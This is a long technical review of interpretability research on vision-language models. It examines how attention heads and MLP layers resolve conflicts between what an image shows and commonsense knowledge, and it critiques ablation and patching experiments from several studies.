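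In ordinary object naming, a head's attention to the image is a poor guide to its importance. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked ten models, including LLaVA-NeXT, to name the main object in a photograph. They cut off many different groups of heads from the image, then fitted a linear regression to predict the right word's logit from which heads were still intact. Each head's coefficient estimates its contribution. The important heads were in the middle and later layers, which agrees with the late location of the image-favouring heads. But a head's contribution did not correlate significantly with its attention to the image, and in the LLaVA models some early heads attended to the image a lot while contributing little. Kim and colleagues averaged attention over all text tokens, so their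 measurement is not quite the same as one taken at the last token.

Ortu and colleagues ran a more specific check of whether the heads attend to the odd part of the picture. For 20 images, they used a segmentation model, SAM3, to outline the object that contradicts commonsense, such as the oranges on an operating table. They averaged the attention maps of the 20 image-favouring heads and divided the mean attention per image token on the object by the mean on the background. A ratio of 1 means that object and background tokens get equal attention on average. The gradient method in the table is a standard alternative that measures how sensitive the image word's score is to small changes in each image token.

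| Median ratio (middle half of the images) | Gemma3 | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|
| Image-favouring heads | 4.41 (1.09–7.85) | 2.05 (1.48–3.33) |
| Gradient method | 1.74 (1.09–2.01) | 1.88 (1.26–2.44) |
| 20 random heads | 0.92 (0.71–1.22) | 1.09 (0.86–1.25) |

Both advantages over the gradient method are statistically significant, but in LLaVA-NeXT the difference is small. In Gemma3 the median is high but the spread is very wide. For a quarter of the images, the heads attended to the odd object hardly more than to the background, or less. The odd object also tends to stand out in the picture, so comparing it with another prominent object, for example the wolf instead of the sun, would better test whether the heads single out the contradiction.

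The researchers then removed the image patches that received the most attention from the image-favouring heads, by setting their vectors to zero before the first layer of the language model. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing the top 10% to 30% of patches made the commonsense word win much more often, and with further removal its share levelled off at around 80%. With no picture, the commonsense word wins in every example, because the researchers chose the examples that way. Removing patches chosen by the gradient method had a smaller effect, and removing the same number at random changed little.

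The experiment shows well that the part of the picture that produces "sun" is fairly small, and that the image-favouring heads attend to it. But a wolf picture without its sun no longer contradicts anything, so the model has little reason to say "sun". The patches were also blank from the first layer on, so neither the question tokens nor any head at any layer could read them. The experiment therefore can't show which heads carried the information, or whether it went straight to the last position, which was one of the questions Ortu and colleagues hoped to answer with it.

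Attending to the right place also doesn't mean that a head determines the answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) compared attention to the image tokens containing the evidence for an answer with attention to the rest. Across several models and datasets, deeper layers attended more to the evidence even when the model answered wrongly.

### Changing the heads' attention

To test whether the 40 heads influence the answer, Ortu and colleagues rescaled their attention at the last token position. With the sign of the strength $\lambda$ as in their results, the image-favouring heads get

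$$A_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1 - \lambda)\, A_{\text{image}}$$

and the knowledge-favouring heads get

$$A_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1 + \lambda)\, A_{\text{text}}$$

where $A_{\text{image}}$ and $A_{\text{text}}$ are a head's attention weights on image tokens and on text tokens. A positive $\lambda$ should make the commonsense word more likely to win, and a negative one should make it less likely. The scaling happens after the step that makes the weights positive and lets them add up to one, so afterwards they need be neither.

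| $\lambda$ | Image attention of image-favouring heads | Text attention of knowledge-favouring heads |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | × 4 | × −2 |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1 | × 0 | × 2 |
| 3 | × −2 | × 4 |

The effects are large only in the direction of commonsense. When pushed that way, LLaVA-NeXT scores the commonsense word above the image word in 74% of examples, and Gemma3 in 83%. When pushed towards the image, LLaVA-NeXT goes down to 16%. The starting points are a little uncertain, because the paper gives 24% for Gemma3 where it describes the examples and 18% where it reports this experiment, and a preprint version has a similar gap for LLaVA-NeXT (27% and 22%). This hardly matters for the rises, which are at least 47 points, but the fall to 16% could be 6 points or 11. There was little room for a larger fall because the image word already scored higher in most examples.

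The meaning of the rises depends on the strength. At $\lambda = 1$, the image-favouring heads stop reading the picture at the last position, which is an ordinary ablation. At $\lambda = 3$, the multiplier is −2, so the heads still read the picture but add what they read with the opposite sign and twice the size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the picture's part of one head's output raises "sun" over "moon" by 1 and the text's part raises it by another 0.2. At $\lambda = 1$, the head still favours "sun" by 0.2. At $\lambda = 3$, it favours "moon" by 1.8 because there is a sun in the picture. An intact attention head can't have negative weights, so no ordinary input would bring it into this state.

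Some of the success also follows arithmetically from how the researchers chose the heads. They picked heads whose outputs score the image word above the commonsense word. If most of that preference comes from the image tokens, reversing their contribution will make the same outputs favour the commonsense word. The result is still informative, because the reversed contributions had to outweigh everything else in the model, and later layers could have compensated for them. But the 74% figure doesn't estimate how often LLaVA-NeXT would answer from commonsense if these heads ignored the picture.

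The model also wouldn't necessarily say the commonsense word in 74% of cases. In LLaVA-NeXT, the average rank of that word among all possible next words falls from 3 without intervention to 31 at $\lambda = 3$, though a few examples where it ranks very low could account for much of this fall. The commonsense word outranks the image word more often than before, but many other words overtake it. So at least part of the shift must come from the image word dropping further than the commonsense word, rather than from the model recovering its knowledge that wolves howl at the moon.

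Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention disturbs the output somewhat, and they limited $\lambda$ to between −3 and 3 to keep the text sensible. They checked this with captions. For a portrait of a boy, LLaVA-NeXT's normal caption mentions blue eyes, a striped shirt and a patterned tie. At $\lambda = 3$ the caption is still fluent, but it leaves out the clothes and mentions a piece of paper or a small object in the child's hand. At $\lambda = 10$ it breaks down into a repeated word fragment. They also measured the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the captions with and without the intervention. It rises most steeply as $\lambda$ moves from zero to 3 in either direction, and more slowly beyond that. The intervention therefore still disturbs the model noticeably within the chosen range, even though the captions stay readable.

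As a control, the researchers applied the same intervention to 100 randomly chosen heads and found no substantial change in how often the commonsense word won. This is good evidence that the effect depends on which heads are rescaled. The control was also large enough. In LLaVA-NeXT, 100 average heads together put about as much attention on the image as 36 image-favouring heads, so rescaling even half of them would have changed nearly as much image attention as the real intervention did.

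However, the random heads come from all layers, while the selected heads are mostly in late layers, where a head's output affects the final scores more directly. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the paper by Ortu and colleagues, used a stricter control of ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the selected set. A control like that could show whether the 40 heads are special or whether other late heads would have a similar effect.

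The number 20 comes from the same experiment. At $\lambda = 3$, the commonsense word's share rose as the researchers included more heads of each kind, but stopped rising after 20. They seem to have used the same examples to choose the heads, set their number and measure the effect, which probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it would on new examples. Every setting changes both groups of heads together, so the headline figures don't show how much of the shift comes from reversing the image-favouring heads and how much from strengthening the knowledge-favouring ones. Altering the last three MLP layers in the same models had only a marginal effect.

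### The same heads with recoloured objects

Ortu and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the recoloured objects of Visual CounterFact and the prompt "The color of the strawberry is", ranking the heads again from scratch. Of the 20 image-favouring heads, 13 were the same as before in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma3. Of the 20 knowledge-favouring heads, 10 were the same in each model.

Two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 would share 0.4 heads on average. Even if both sets were drawn only from the last eight layers of LLaVA-NeXT, they would share only about 1.6. The actual overlap is far larger than chance would produce, which also partly addresses the concern about selecting and testing on the same examples. A positive $\lambda$ again made both models favour the usual colour more often. A negative $\lambda$ had almost no effect because the models already followed the picture nearly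 every time.

Half of the knowledge-favouring heads differed between the two datasets, compared with about a third of the image-favouring heads. Knowing that strawberries are red and knowing what wolves howl at may depend on partly different heads, while reading answers from images may rely more on the same heads. With 20 heads per group, the difference is too small to draw a conclusion.

### Are these heads specific to conflicts?

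The overlap has two possible explanations. The image-favouring heads could be a mechanism for conflicts, active when the picture and the model's knowledge disagree. Or they could be heads that write down what is in the picture, in any picture, and we notice them in a conflict because only there does the image word differ from the commonsense word. Ortu and colleagues argue for the first and tested it with 1,000 yes/no questions from POPE. They set the image-favouring heads' attention to the image to zero at the last token position and measured accuracy:

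| Accuracy on POPE | No image | Normal | Image-favouring heads cut off from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Cutting these heads off from the image doesn't reduce the models' performance, but removing the image entirely leaves them no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the heads aren't needed for general visual understanding and form a dedicated mechanism for resolving conflicts.

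The first half of that conclusion is fair for questions of this kind, but the second half doesn't follow. POPE answers are "yes" or "no", and a head that writes "sun", "blue" or "oranges" when it reads those things in a picture would contribute little to a "yes". Cutting it off could therefore leave POPE accuracy at 0.87 even if the head were important whenever the model has to name something. The intervention was also milder than in the main experiment. It used $\lambda = 1$, where the heads stop reading the picture, while the large shifts towards commonsense involved strengths up to 3, where the heads work against it. A fair comparison would apply exactly the same change to the conflict examples and leave the knowledge-favouring heads alone.

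Redundancy among heads further weakens the null result. Kim and colleagues cut individual heads of LLaVA-1.5 off from the image during object naming. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit. In all their models, a fairly small group of heads was enough to restore most of the answer's score, but lowering it required removing many more, presumably because other heads carried the same information. Twenty heads could therefore help answer POPE questions even if removing them had no visible effect.

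There is also evidence that heads specialise in certain kinds of words when nothing is in conflict. Basile and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs consist largely of directions that belong to related words. In Mistral-7B, a text-only model, they found a head in layer 25 that mostly writes months and one in layer 30 that mostly writes numbers. In vision-language models, editing about 1% of the heads, chosen for a concept such as colours, suppressed or strengthened that concept in image classification and captions. A late head that writes colours would favour "blue" over "red" for a blue strawberry without weighing the image against memory. It wouldn't obviously favour "sun" over "moon", though, so the 13 and 14 shared heads probably have a broader role than writing colours.

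One of their comparisons also bears on the ranking method. In Mistral-7B, they reversed the outputs of heads that specialise in country names, and performance fell more on questions with a country as the answer than on other questions. When they instead chose the heads by average logit-lens score for country names, performance fell equally on both kinds of question. The heads chosen this way therefore matter for answering questions but aren't specific to countries. Ortu and colleagues chose their heads by comparing two words, which removes some of this problem, but their ranking is also based on the logit lens.

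*SparseMM* (2025) used tasks in which a model reads text in an image. It traced each word the model produced back to the image patch where the word is written, then ranked heads by how much they attend to that patch. Fewer than 5% of heads were "visual heads" by this measure. In a model with 1,024 heads, that would be up to about 50, so 20 image-favouring heads could all be among them.

The object-naming task of Kim and colleagues would be a better control than POPE, because the model has to produce a word such as "dog" without a hint from the question, and nothing in the photograph contradicts what the model knows. If cutting off LLaVA-NeXT's 20 image-favouring heads from the image made it worse at this task, those heads would seem to help produce visual words in general, whether or not there is a conflict. If the model named the dog just as well while its answer about the wolf changed from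 "sun" to "moon", the case for a mechanism specific to conflicts would be much stronger.

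## Do attention heads also supply commonsense answers?

Some attention heads help produce commonsense answers, even though attention layers as a whole mostly favour the image. In the five vision-language models that Lietzow and colleagues tested, removing 8 to 24 heads turned most commonsense answers into image answers. It is less clear whether these heads supply the commonsense answer themselves or only affect whether the model answers from the image or from commonsense. Researchers studying text-only models had already met the same difficulty.

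### Memory heads in text-only models

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, wrote prompts that state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. They applied the logit lens to each head's output to find heads that favoured either the remembered "Warsaw" or the prompt's "London". In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4b, they found a "memory head" in layer 15. When they multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, which reverses the head's contribution rather than just removing it, the model gave the prompt's city in 88% of cases and the remembered one in 4%. Getting the model to favour the remembered city was harder, and the method did not work reliably for other kinds of facts.

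Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, strongly shifted models' answers toward either memory or the prompt by removing attention heads alone. They used path patching to find "memory heads" and "context heads" in eight models. On average, removing the context heads raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing the memory heads raised the share from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. The researchers chose the heads using questions about capitals, but removing them also affected answers about other facts, to varying degrees. In LLaMA2-7B, the share of answers from memory rose from 18.8% to 73.7% for questions about official languages, while in GPT-2 XL it rose only from 41.5% to 53.1% for questions about continents.

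An attention head can only move information between positions, and "Warsaw" appears nowhere in the prompt, so it is not obvious how a head could supply it. Jin and colleagues suggest that early MLP layers add facts about Poland to the vector at the word "Poland", and that a later head copies "Warsaw" from there to the last position. Two of their results fit this. Removing early MLP layers damaged the answers far more than removing late ones, and answers from memory became less probable when the last position could not attend to the country's name. In the strawberry example, a head could likewise deliver the commonsense answer by copying "red" from the word "strawberry" in the question, where an earlier MLP layer would have retrieved it. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, add that attention can also suppress such retrieval, at least when the prompt names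 the subject and contradicts what the model learned about it.

A head can also favour the remembered answer without carrying any knowledge. In their earlier text-only paper, Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts that state a falsehood, such as that the iPhone was developed by Google, and then repeat the sentence without its last word. Two heads in the last two layers accounted for almost 70% of the push towards "Apple". These heads attend mostly to the word "Google" and lower its score rather than raising the score of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied this attention by five, the remembered answer scored higher than the false one in 50% of prompts, up from 4%.

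The logit lens would classify both as knowledge-favouring heads, though neither needs to store any knowledge about phones. Some of the knowledge-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3 may work the same way. As a group, these heads attend to the image slightly more than the average head, which makes sense if some of them read "sun" from the picture and lower its score.

The distinction between memory heads and context heads is also less stable than the names suggest. In Llama 3.1 8B, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* found one head that strongly favoured the prompt's false answer, while many heads each contributed a little to the true answer. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ranked the heads of Gemma-2b by how much removing each one raised the probability of the false answer. They used prompts with a single false sentence,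 then repeated the test with a paragraph supporting the falsehood. The effect reversed for two of the top four heads, so a head that supports memory with one prompt can oppose it with another. Removing one of these two heads raised the false answer's probability by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

### Removing a few heads turns "red" into "blue"

Lietzow and colleagues carried this kind of experiment over to pictures, with their "here" and "usually" questions about recoloured objects. Their five models, from 3 to 10 billion parameters, belong to three families: Qwen-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma. In each model, they selected the promoting heads by patching and then removed them all together, at the last token position only:

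| Model | Promoting heads | Usable pictures (of 467) | "Usually" answers flipped | "Here" answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 73 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 212 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 80 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 121 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 177 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

When an answer flips, the models still name a colour, and under the "usually" question that colour is the one in the picture. This and the small effect on "here" answers make it unlikely that removing the heads simply damages the models. The promoting heads make up 1.6% to 3.8% of all heads. The often-quoted figure of 2.5% to 4.8% also includes the suppressing heads, whose removal flips at most 19.2% of "usually" answers.

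The researchers chose the heads and measured the flips on the same pictures, which could exaggerate the effect. However, the choice of heads depends little on which pictures are used. When they repeated the selection five times per model, each time with four fifths of the pictures, they got the same promoting heads in 19 of 25 runs. The other six differed by one to three heads.

The models differ in how much depends on a single head. In PaliGemma 3B, removing one head in layer 15 flips 58.7% of "usually" answers. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing any single head flips at most 9.4%, and most of the answers that flip when the whole group is removed stay the same whichever single head is removed. The same is true of only 35.3% of the answers that flip when the group is removed in PaliGemma 3B. Even when removing one head doesn't change the answer, it reduces the lead of "red" over "blue" by 0.2 to 1.7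 logits. In Qwen-VL 7B, the effect seems to be spread across the heads in the group, so a search for one decisive head would have missed most of them.

Patching a single head rarely restores the commonsense answer. Inserting one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run flips 26.9% to 74.0% of answers, changing the commonsense answer ("red") to the image answer ("blue"). The reverse patch, from "usually" into "here", flips at most 2.6% of answers to "red". Lietzow and colleagues take these results as evidence that the heads are sufficient to restore commonsense answers, but only the reverse patch tests that.

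This suggests that the promoting heads can support either answer, depending on the question. In Qwen-VL 7B, inserting a head's "here" output flips far more answers than removing the head does. Even the lowest patching figure, 26.9%, is nearly three times the highest removal figure, 9.4%. So under the "here" question, these heads must push towards the picture's colour. Under the "usually" question, "blue" wins without them, so they help "red" to win.

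### Routing heads and writing heads

To find out what these heads contribute, Lietzow and colleagues subtracted each head's output under "usually" from its output under "here" and read the difference with the logit lens. In every model, a few late-layer heads place the picture's colour among the top 20 words in more than 80% of examples. The researchers call these *writing heads* because they write the answer into the residual stream in a form that the final step can turn directly into a word. Most of the other heads are earlier *routing heads*, which change what information later parts of the model receive. The picture's colour almost never appears in their top 20, even though the answer depends on them.

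A routing head might, for example, signal that the question is about strawberries in general. A later head could then attend more to the word "strawberry" and less to the picture. The first head would have a large effect on the answer even though its output doesn't point to any colour. The influential head in PaliGemma 3B is probably a routing head, since it sits in the model's earliest layer that contains a promoting head.

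In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads shift attention between image and text, giving the image a share that is 0.19 to 0.24 higher on average under the "here" question than under the "usually" question. PaliGemma's heads give the image between 0.5 and 0.9 of their attention under both questions, and the average difference is close to zero. Their outputs still change, so they must be extracting different content from much the same places.

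This is probably because the models differ in which tokens can attend to which. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, a token can attend only to earlier tokens. When the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the image tokens contain the same information for both questions, and a head can use them differently only by changing how much it attends to them. In PaliGemma, image tokens can also attend to the question, so they can contain different information depending on whether the question uses "here" or "usually". A head can then pass on a different answer without changing where it attends.

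These results don't prove that the writing heads write "red". The test measures the difference between two outputs, so a head that writes "blue" under "here" and nothing under "usually" would also pass. The removals do show that the group as a whole favours "red" under the "usually" question, but it could do so by raising "red", by lowering "blue" as the GPT-2 heads lower "Google", or by directing later layers to the right source. A simple test would be to remove both the picture and the heads, then ask what colour strawberries usually are. If the model no longer answered "red", the heads would be part of how it retrieves the colour. If it still did, they would more likely be needed to stop the picture from determining the answer.

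### The same heads with odd scenes

To test whether heads also write answers other than colours, Lietzow and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 42 unusual scenes from WHOOPS!, the collection WHOOPS-AHA! is based on. They rewrote each caption as two questions, one with "here" and one with "generally". For a snowplow clearing sand, these elicit "sand" and "snow". For each model, they kept only the scenes where its two answers differed, which left between 17 and 33.

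| Model | Scenes | Colour heads found again | "Generally" answers flipped | "Here" answers flipped | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 26 | 8 of 9 | 57.7% | 11.5% | 0.008 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 33 | 19 of 21 | 48.5% | 6.1% | 0.001 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21 | 20 of 24 | 38.1% | 14.3% | 0.227 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 17 | 7 of 8 | 58.8% | 11.8% | 0.039 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 27 | 12 of 12 | 59.3% | 3.7% | below 0.001 |

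The overlap between the heads is much larger than chance would predict. In LLaVA-NeXT, the procedure selected 26 promoting heads on the new scenes, and two random sets of 24 and 26 heads out of 1,024 would share less than one head on average. So the heads can't be specific to colours or to the word "usually".

The flip rates are weaker evidence because the samples are small. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing the heads changed 8 of 21 "generally" answers and 3 of 21 "here" answers, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference is statistically significant in the other four models. But the researchers chose which heads to remove using the same few scenes on which they tested the removal. Removing only the heads already known from the colour pictures would have been a stricter test, though the result would probably have been similar given the overlap.

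### Is the image really the default?

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the image by default and answer from commonsense only when a small set of heads overrides that default. The models' behaviour gives this some support, since they answer the "usually" question correctly for only 17.7% to 55.7% of pictures when the object has a false colour. But the default may hold only for some kinds of question. When counting, for instance, models often give the usual number even though the picture shows another.

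The difference in flip rates could also come partly from how far ahead each answer was before any heads were removed. Suppose that "red" leads by 1 logit under "usually" and "blue" leads by 6 under "here" (invented numbers), and that removing some heads reduces each lead by 2 logits. Under "usually", "blue" now leads by 1, so the answer flips. Under "here", "blue" still leads by 4, so the answer stays the same. The heads would influence both answers equally, but the flip rate would be 100% under "usually" and zero under "here".

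Something like this seems quite likely, because the models get the "usually" question wrong so often that many of their correct answers probably win by only a small margin. It would also explain why patching promoting heads moves the scores in both directions but flips answers almost only in one. To separate the influence on an answer from the size of its lead, one would have to report how much each removal lowers the logits of the "here" answers as well as the "usually" answers.

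The researchers kept only pictures for which a model answers both questions correctly, so the results cover only cases in which the model gives the commonsense answer when the question calls for it. They don't explain why a model fails to give that answer in other cases, where the promoting heads may be too weak or may never receive the right information.

The wording is a more basic problem, because the heads may simply be following the word "usually" as an instruction. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 language models on text-only prompts that state a false fact. Rephrasing the question, with the same fact and model, changed the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. The largest change was in Qwen3-14B, between a plain question and a sentence that begins with "Of course". A head that responds to such wording could determine which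 source the model uses without comparing the two.

Lietzow and colleagues checked this by changing the picture and keeping the question, and their results make the idea of a default harder to defend. In Qwen-VL 3B, removing the promoting heads found this way flips 40.6% of "here" answers and hardly any "usually" answers. The pattern is the same in LLaVA-NeXT (32.1% and 3.8%) and weaker in Qwen-VL 7B (9.0% and 0.5%), so image answers in these three models also depend on particular heads. The pattern reverses in PaliGemma 10B, where removing the heads flips only 1.8% of "here" answers and 25.7% of "usually" answers.

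The researchers point out that even 40.6% is well below the 68% to 96% in the main experiment, so image answers are still harder to disrupt. The 61% overlap between the heads found by the two methods doesn't distinguish promoting heads from suppressing ones, so a shared head could have opposite roles in the two experiments. This may explain why removing two overlapping groups of heads in Qwen-VL 3B has such different effects.

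This check also changes the comparison with text-only models. Lietzow and colleagues contrast their lopsided result with the fairly even one of Jin and colleagues, who removed one group of heads to weaken answers from memory and a different group to weaken answers from the prompt. The 0.8% to 7.5% in Lietzow and colleagues' main experiment instead comes from removing heads that matter for "usually" answers and checking whether "here" answers survive. The closer equivalent for images is the 1.8% to 40.6% from the second group. On that comparison, vision-language models still look more lopsided than text-only ones, but for some of them the difference is much smaller.

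Only attention can bring the picture's content to the last position, so "by default" also can't mean that the model gets the image answer without attention. More plausibly, it means that many heads carry this content and can replace one another, which fits what Kim and colleagues found when models only had to name an object. Commonsense answers under a "usually" question would then be easier to disrupt because they depend on fewer heads. The evidence supports this narrower claim better than it supports a default with an override.

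### Why whole attention layers can still favour the image

These results don't contradict the finding that attention layers lean towards the image, because a few heads can oppose the rest of their layer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 28 of a layer's 32 heads favour "blue" by 0.1 logits each and the other four favour "red" by 0.5 each. The 28 heads add 2.8 to the score of "blue" relative to "red" and the four subtract 2.0, so the layer as a whole favours "blue" by 0.8. If "red" is ahead by 1 in the final scores, removing the four heads puts "blue" ahead by 1.

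If the same thing happened in most examples, the measure that Ortu and colleagues use for whole layers would strongly favour the image and would not reveal the four heads. The knowledge-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3 are hidden in the same way. In GPT-2, the last attention layer as a whole even favours the true answer, by about 0.8 logits, mainly because of one of the two heads that lower the false word.

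Routing heads are even harder to detect in a layer-level analysis, because their influence appears only in later layers. Some of that influence may appear as an MLP layer that favours "red".

The type of prompt may also matter. The results for whole layers come from unfinished sentences that call for neither answer. With a "usually" question, attention layers as a whole might well lean less towards the image, or even towards commonsense. Applying Ortu and colleagues' layer measure to the "usually" runs would test this.

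### Heads inherited from the language model

Attention heads can also bring in expectations when the prompt doesn't request them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied captions in which LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) mentions objects that are not in the picture, such as a bicycle in a busy street scene. Their prompt only requests a detailed description, so these heads can't just be responding to a word like "usually".

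Using 1,500 photographs, the researchers set the output of one attention layer or one MLP layer at a time to zero and measured how much the probability of the invented objects fell. On average, removing an attention layer had 3.5 times the effect of removing an MLP layer, although the MLP layers have twice as many parameters. At first sight, this contradicts the idea that MLP layers, rather than attention layers, supply the expectations.

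But the comparison doesn't show where the expectation of a bicycle comes from. Removing an attention layer also cuts the model off from the words it has already written, and without "street" and "cars" there is little reason to expect a bicycle, wherever the model stores that association. The figure also doesn't subtract the effect on words for objects that are in the image, so part of it may reflect how much any word depends on attention.

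Yang and colleagues ranked all 1,024 heads by how much more removing each one affected invented objects than real ones. The top 20, which they call *hallucination heads*, are mostly in the middle and late layers. Their attention to the text, including the caption generated so far, is 4.75 times their attention to the image.

These heads behave much as they did before the model was trained on images. LLaVA-1.5 is built on the text-only model Vicuna, so the researchers ran the same captions through Vicuna, with a placeholder instead of the picture, and compared where each head attends within the text. The two models' attention patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.84 for the top hallucination head and 0.63 for the lowest-ranked head (1 would mean identical patterns). When the researchers repeated the model's training on questions about pictures, attention also changed more slowly in the top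 three hallucination heads than in the three lowest-ranked heads. The hallucination heads seem to have learned to predict a likely next word from the preceding text, and training with pictures seems to have changed this only a little.

Changing the heads' attention supports this. Reducing their attention to text lowered the share of invented objects. Increasing their attention to the image had no effect, nor did making the same changes to random heads. Removing all attention to text made the captions worse, so Yang and colleagues removed it only when a head gave more than 40% of its attention to text. This lowered the share of captions with at least one invented object from 51.8% to 29.6%. In a second model, MiniGPT-4, a similar intervention with a 50% threshold lowered it only from 40.6% to 35.2%.

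Naming a bicycle that is absent from a photograph differs somewhat from calling a strawberry red when the picture shows it as blue. The photograph contains nothing that the model must name instead of the bicycle, so the heads may only supply an answer when the image offers no competing one. A test on recoloured objects is needed to find out whether they can also promote an object's usual colour when the image clearly shows a different one.

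## What do the MLP layers contribute?

MLP layers seem to support commonsense answers at two kinds of token position. At the last position, removing a few late MLP layers turns some commonsense answers into image answers, though the number varies greatly between models. At the positions that name or show the subject of the question, earlier MLP layers help the model recall facts about it. Most of the evidence about these earlier positions comes from conflicts between memory and text. In these conflicts, showing a picture of the subject can make a model rely more on its memory.

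### Why researchers look for knowledge in MLP layers

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described an MLP layer as a memory that the model searches by content. Without bias terms, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V = \sum_{i} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, each row $k_i$ of the matrix $K$ is a *key*, and each row $v_i$ of $V$ is the corresponding *value*. The function $f$ sets negative numbers to zero or does something similar. The better $x$ matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to the residual stream. If one key matches text about howling wolves and its value points towards "moon", the layer will raise the score of "moon" once attention has brought in enough of the sentence. The recent models in the image experiments use a variant in which the weight of each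 value is the product of two match scores. This weight can be negative, so the same value can also lower the score of "moon".

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer text-only model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten keys per layer and collected the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Passages for keys in the lower layers often shared only their last word, while those for keys in the upper layers tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

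The researchers then read the values as scores for words, much as the logit lens does. In the upper layers, a value's highest-scoring word matched the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with about 0.0004% expected by chance. The link is therefore real, but the two words differed for the great majority of key-value pairs.

Other results from the same experiments fit less well with the idea of looking up a fact. In at least 68% of examples, a layer's top word was not the top word of any single value, because the layer blends hundreds of them. When an MLP layer changed which word was leading in the residual stream, the new leader was rarely the layer's own top word. Geva and colleagues suggest that the layer may "veto" the leading word, letting another overtake it. Similarly, the late MLP layers in McGrath and colleagues' experiments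 lower the score of whichever word is leading.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) linked MLP layers to particular facts using *causal tracing*, an early form of activation patching. They added noise to the tokens that name a subject so that the model could no longer recall a fact about it, then restored internal activations to see which ones brought the fact back. MLP layers at the subject's tokens mattered a good deal, though Zhang and Nanda found that this kind of noise can exaggerate this effect.

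*Summing Up the Facts* reports that when a text-only model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", some components raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum and others raise the scores of country names. Both groups raise the score of "Italy", so the model can answer "Italy" even if no single component would have produced that answer alone. If commonsense answers arise in the same way, "red" may not be stored in any one place in the model.

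### Removing MLP layers at the last position

Ortu and colleagues' logit-lens counts suggested that MLP layers favour commonsense. To test whether changing these layers affects the answer, they intervened on the last three MLP layers of LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3 at the last token position. The commonsense word won only slightly more often than before, a much smaller change than when they rescaled attention heads. They conclude that attention, not the MLP layers, mainly mediates the conflict.

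However, three layers are a small part of 32 or 48, and the choice of layers can matter. Lietzow and colleagues searched all MLP layers of their five models by patching, with the same "here" and "usually" questions they used to find attention heads. In Qwen-VL 3B, the promoting MLP layers are layers 30 to 32 of 36, counting from zero. An experiment on the last three layers would have missed all of them.

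They then removed the selected MLP layers, again only at the last position. The table gives the share of "usually" answers that changed to the colour in the picture. For the three models with no promoting MLP layers, it gives the result for the suppressing layers.

| Model | MLP layers removed | Layers found by changing the question | Layers found by changing the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | Promoting | 74.0% | 71.0% |
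| Qwen-VL 7B | Promoting | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Suppressing | 23.8% | 38.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | Suppressing | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| PaliGemma 10B | Suppressing | 11.3% | 10.5% |

The same removals flip at most 1.5% of "here" answers in every row. In Qwen-VL 3B, removing the promoting MLP layers flips 54 of 73 answers, almost as many as the 62 flipped by removing the promoting heads. In the other models, removing the heads has a much larger effect than removing the MLP layers.

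The last column is better evidence for the division between attention and MLP layers than the counts are. In Qwen-VL 3B, removing the attention heads found by changing the picture damages image answers, but removing the MLP layers found in the same way damages commonsense answers. So the MLP layers support commonsense answers regardless of the search method, whereas attention heads can support either answer.

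The smaller figures are harder to interpret because many "usually" answers probably win by a narrow margin and may flip after almost any disturbance. In Qwen-VL 3B, removing the suppressing MLP layers, which should matter less, still flips 11.0% of "usually" answers. PaliGemma 10B's 11.3% may therefore be due almost entirely to these narrow margins. Removing randomly chosen MLP layers would show how many flips to expect from disturbance alone.

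### How can a suppressing layer support commonsense?

The results for suppressing layers seem contradictory. Inserting the output of such a layer from the "usually" run into the "here" run moves the answer away from "red". But removing the layer from the "usually" run also makes the model stop answering "red" in some examples.

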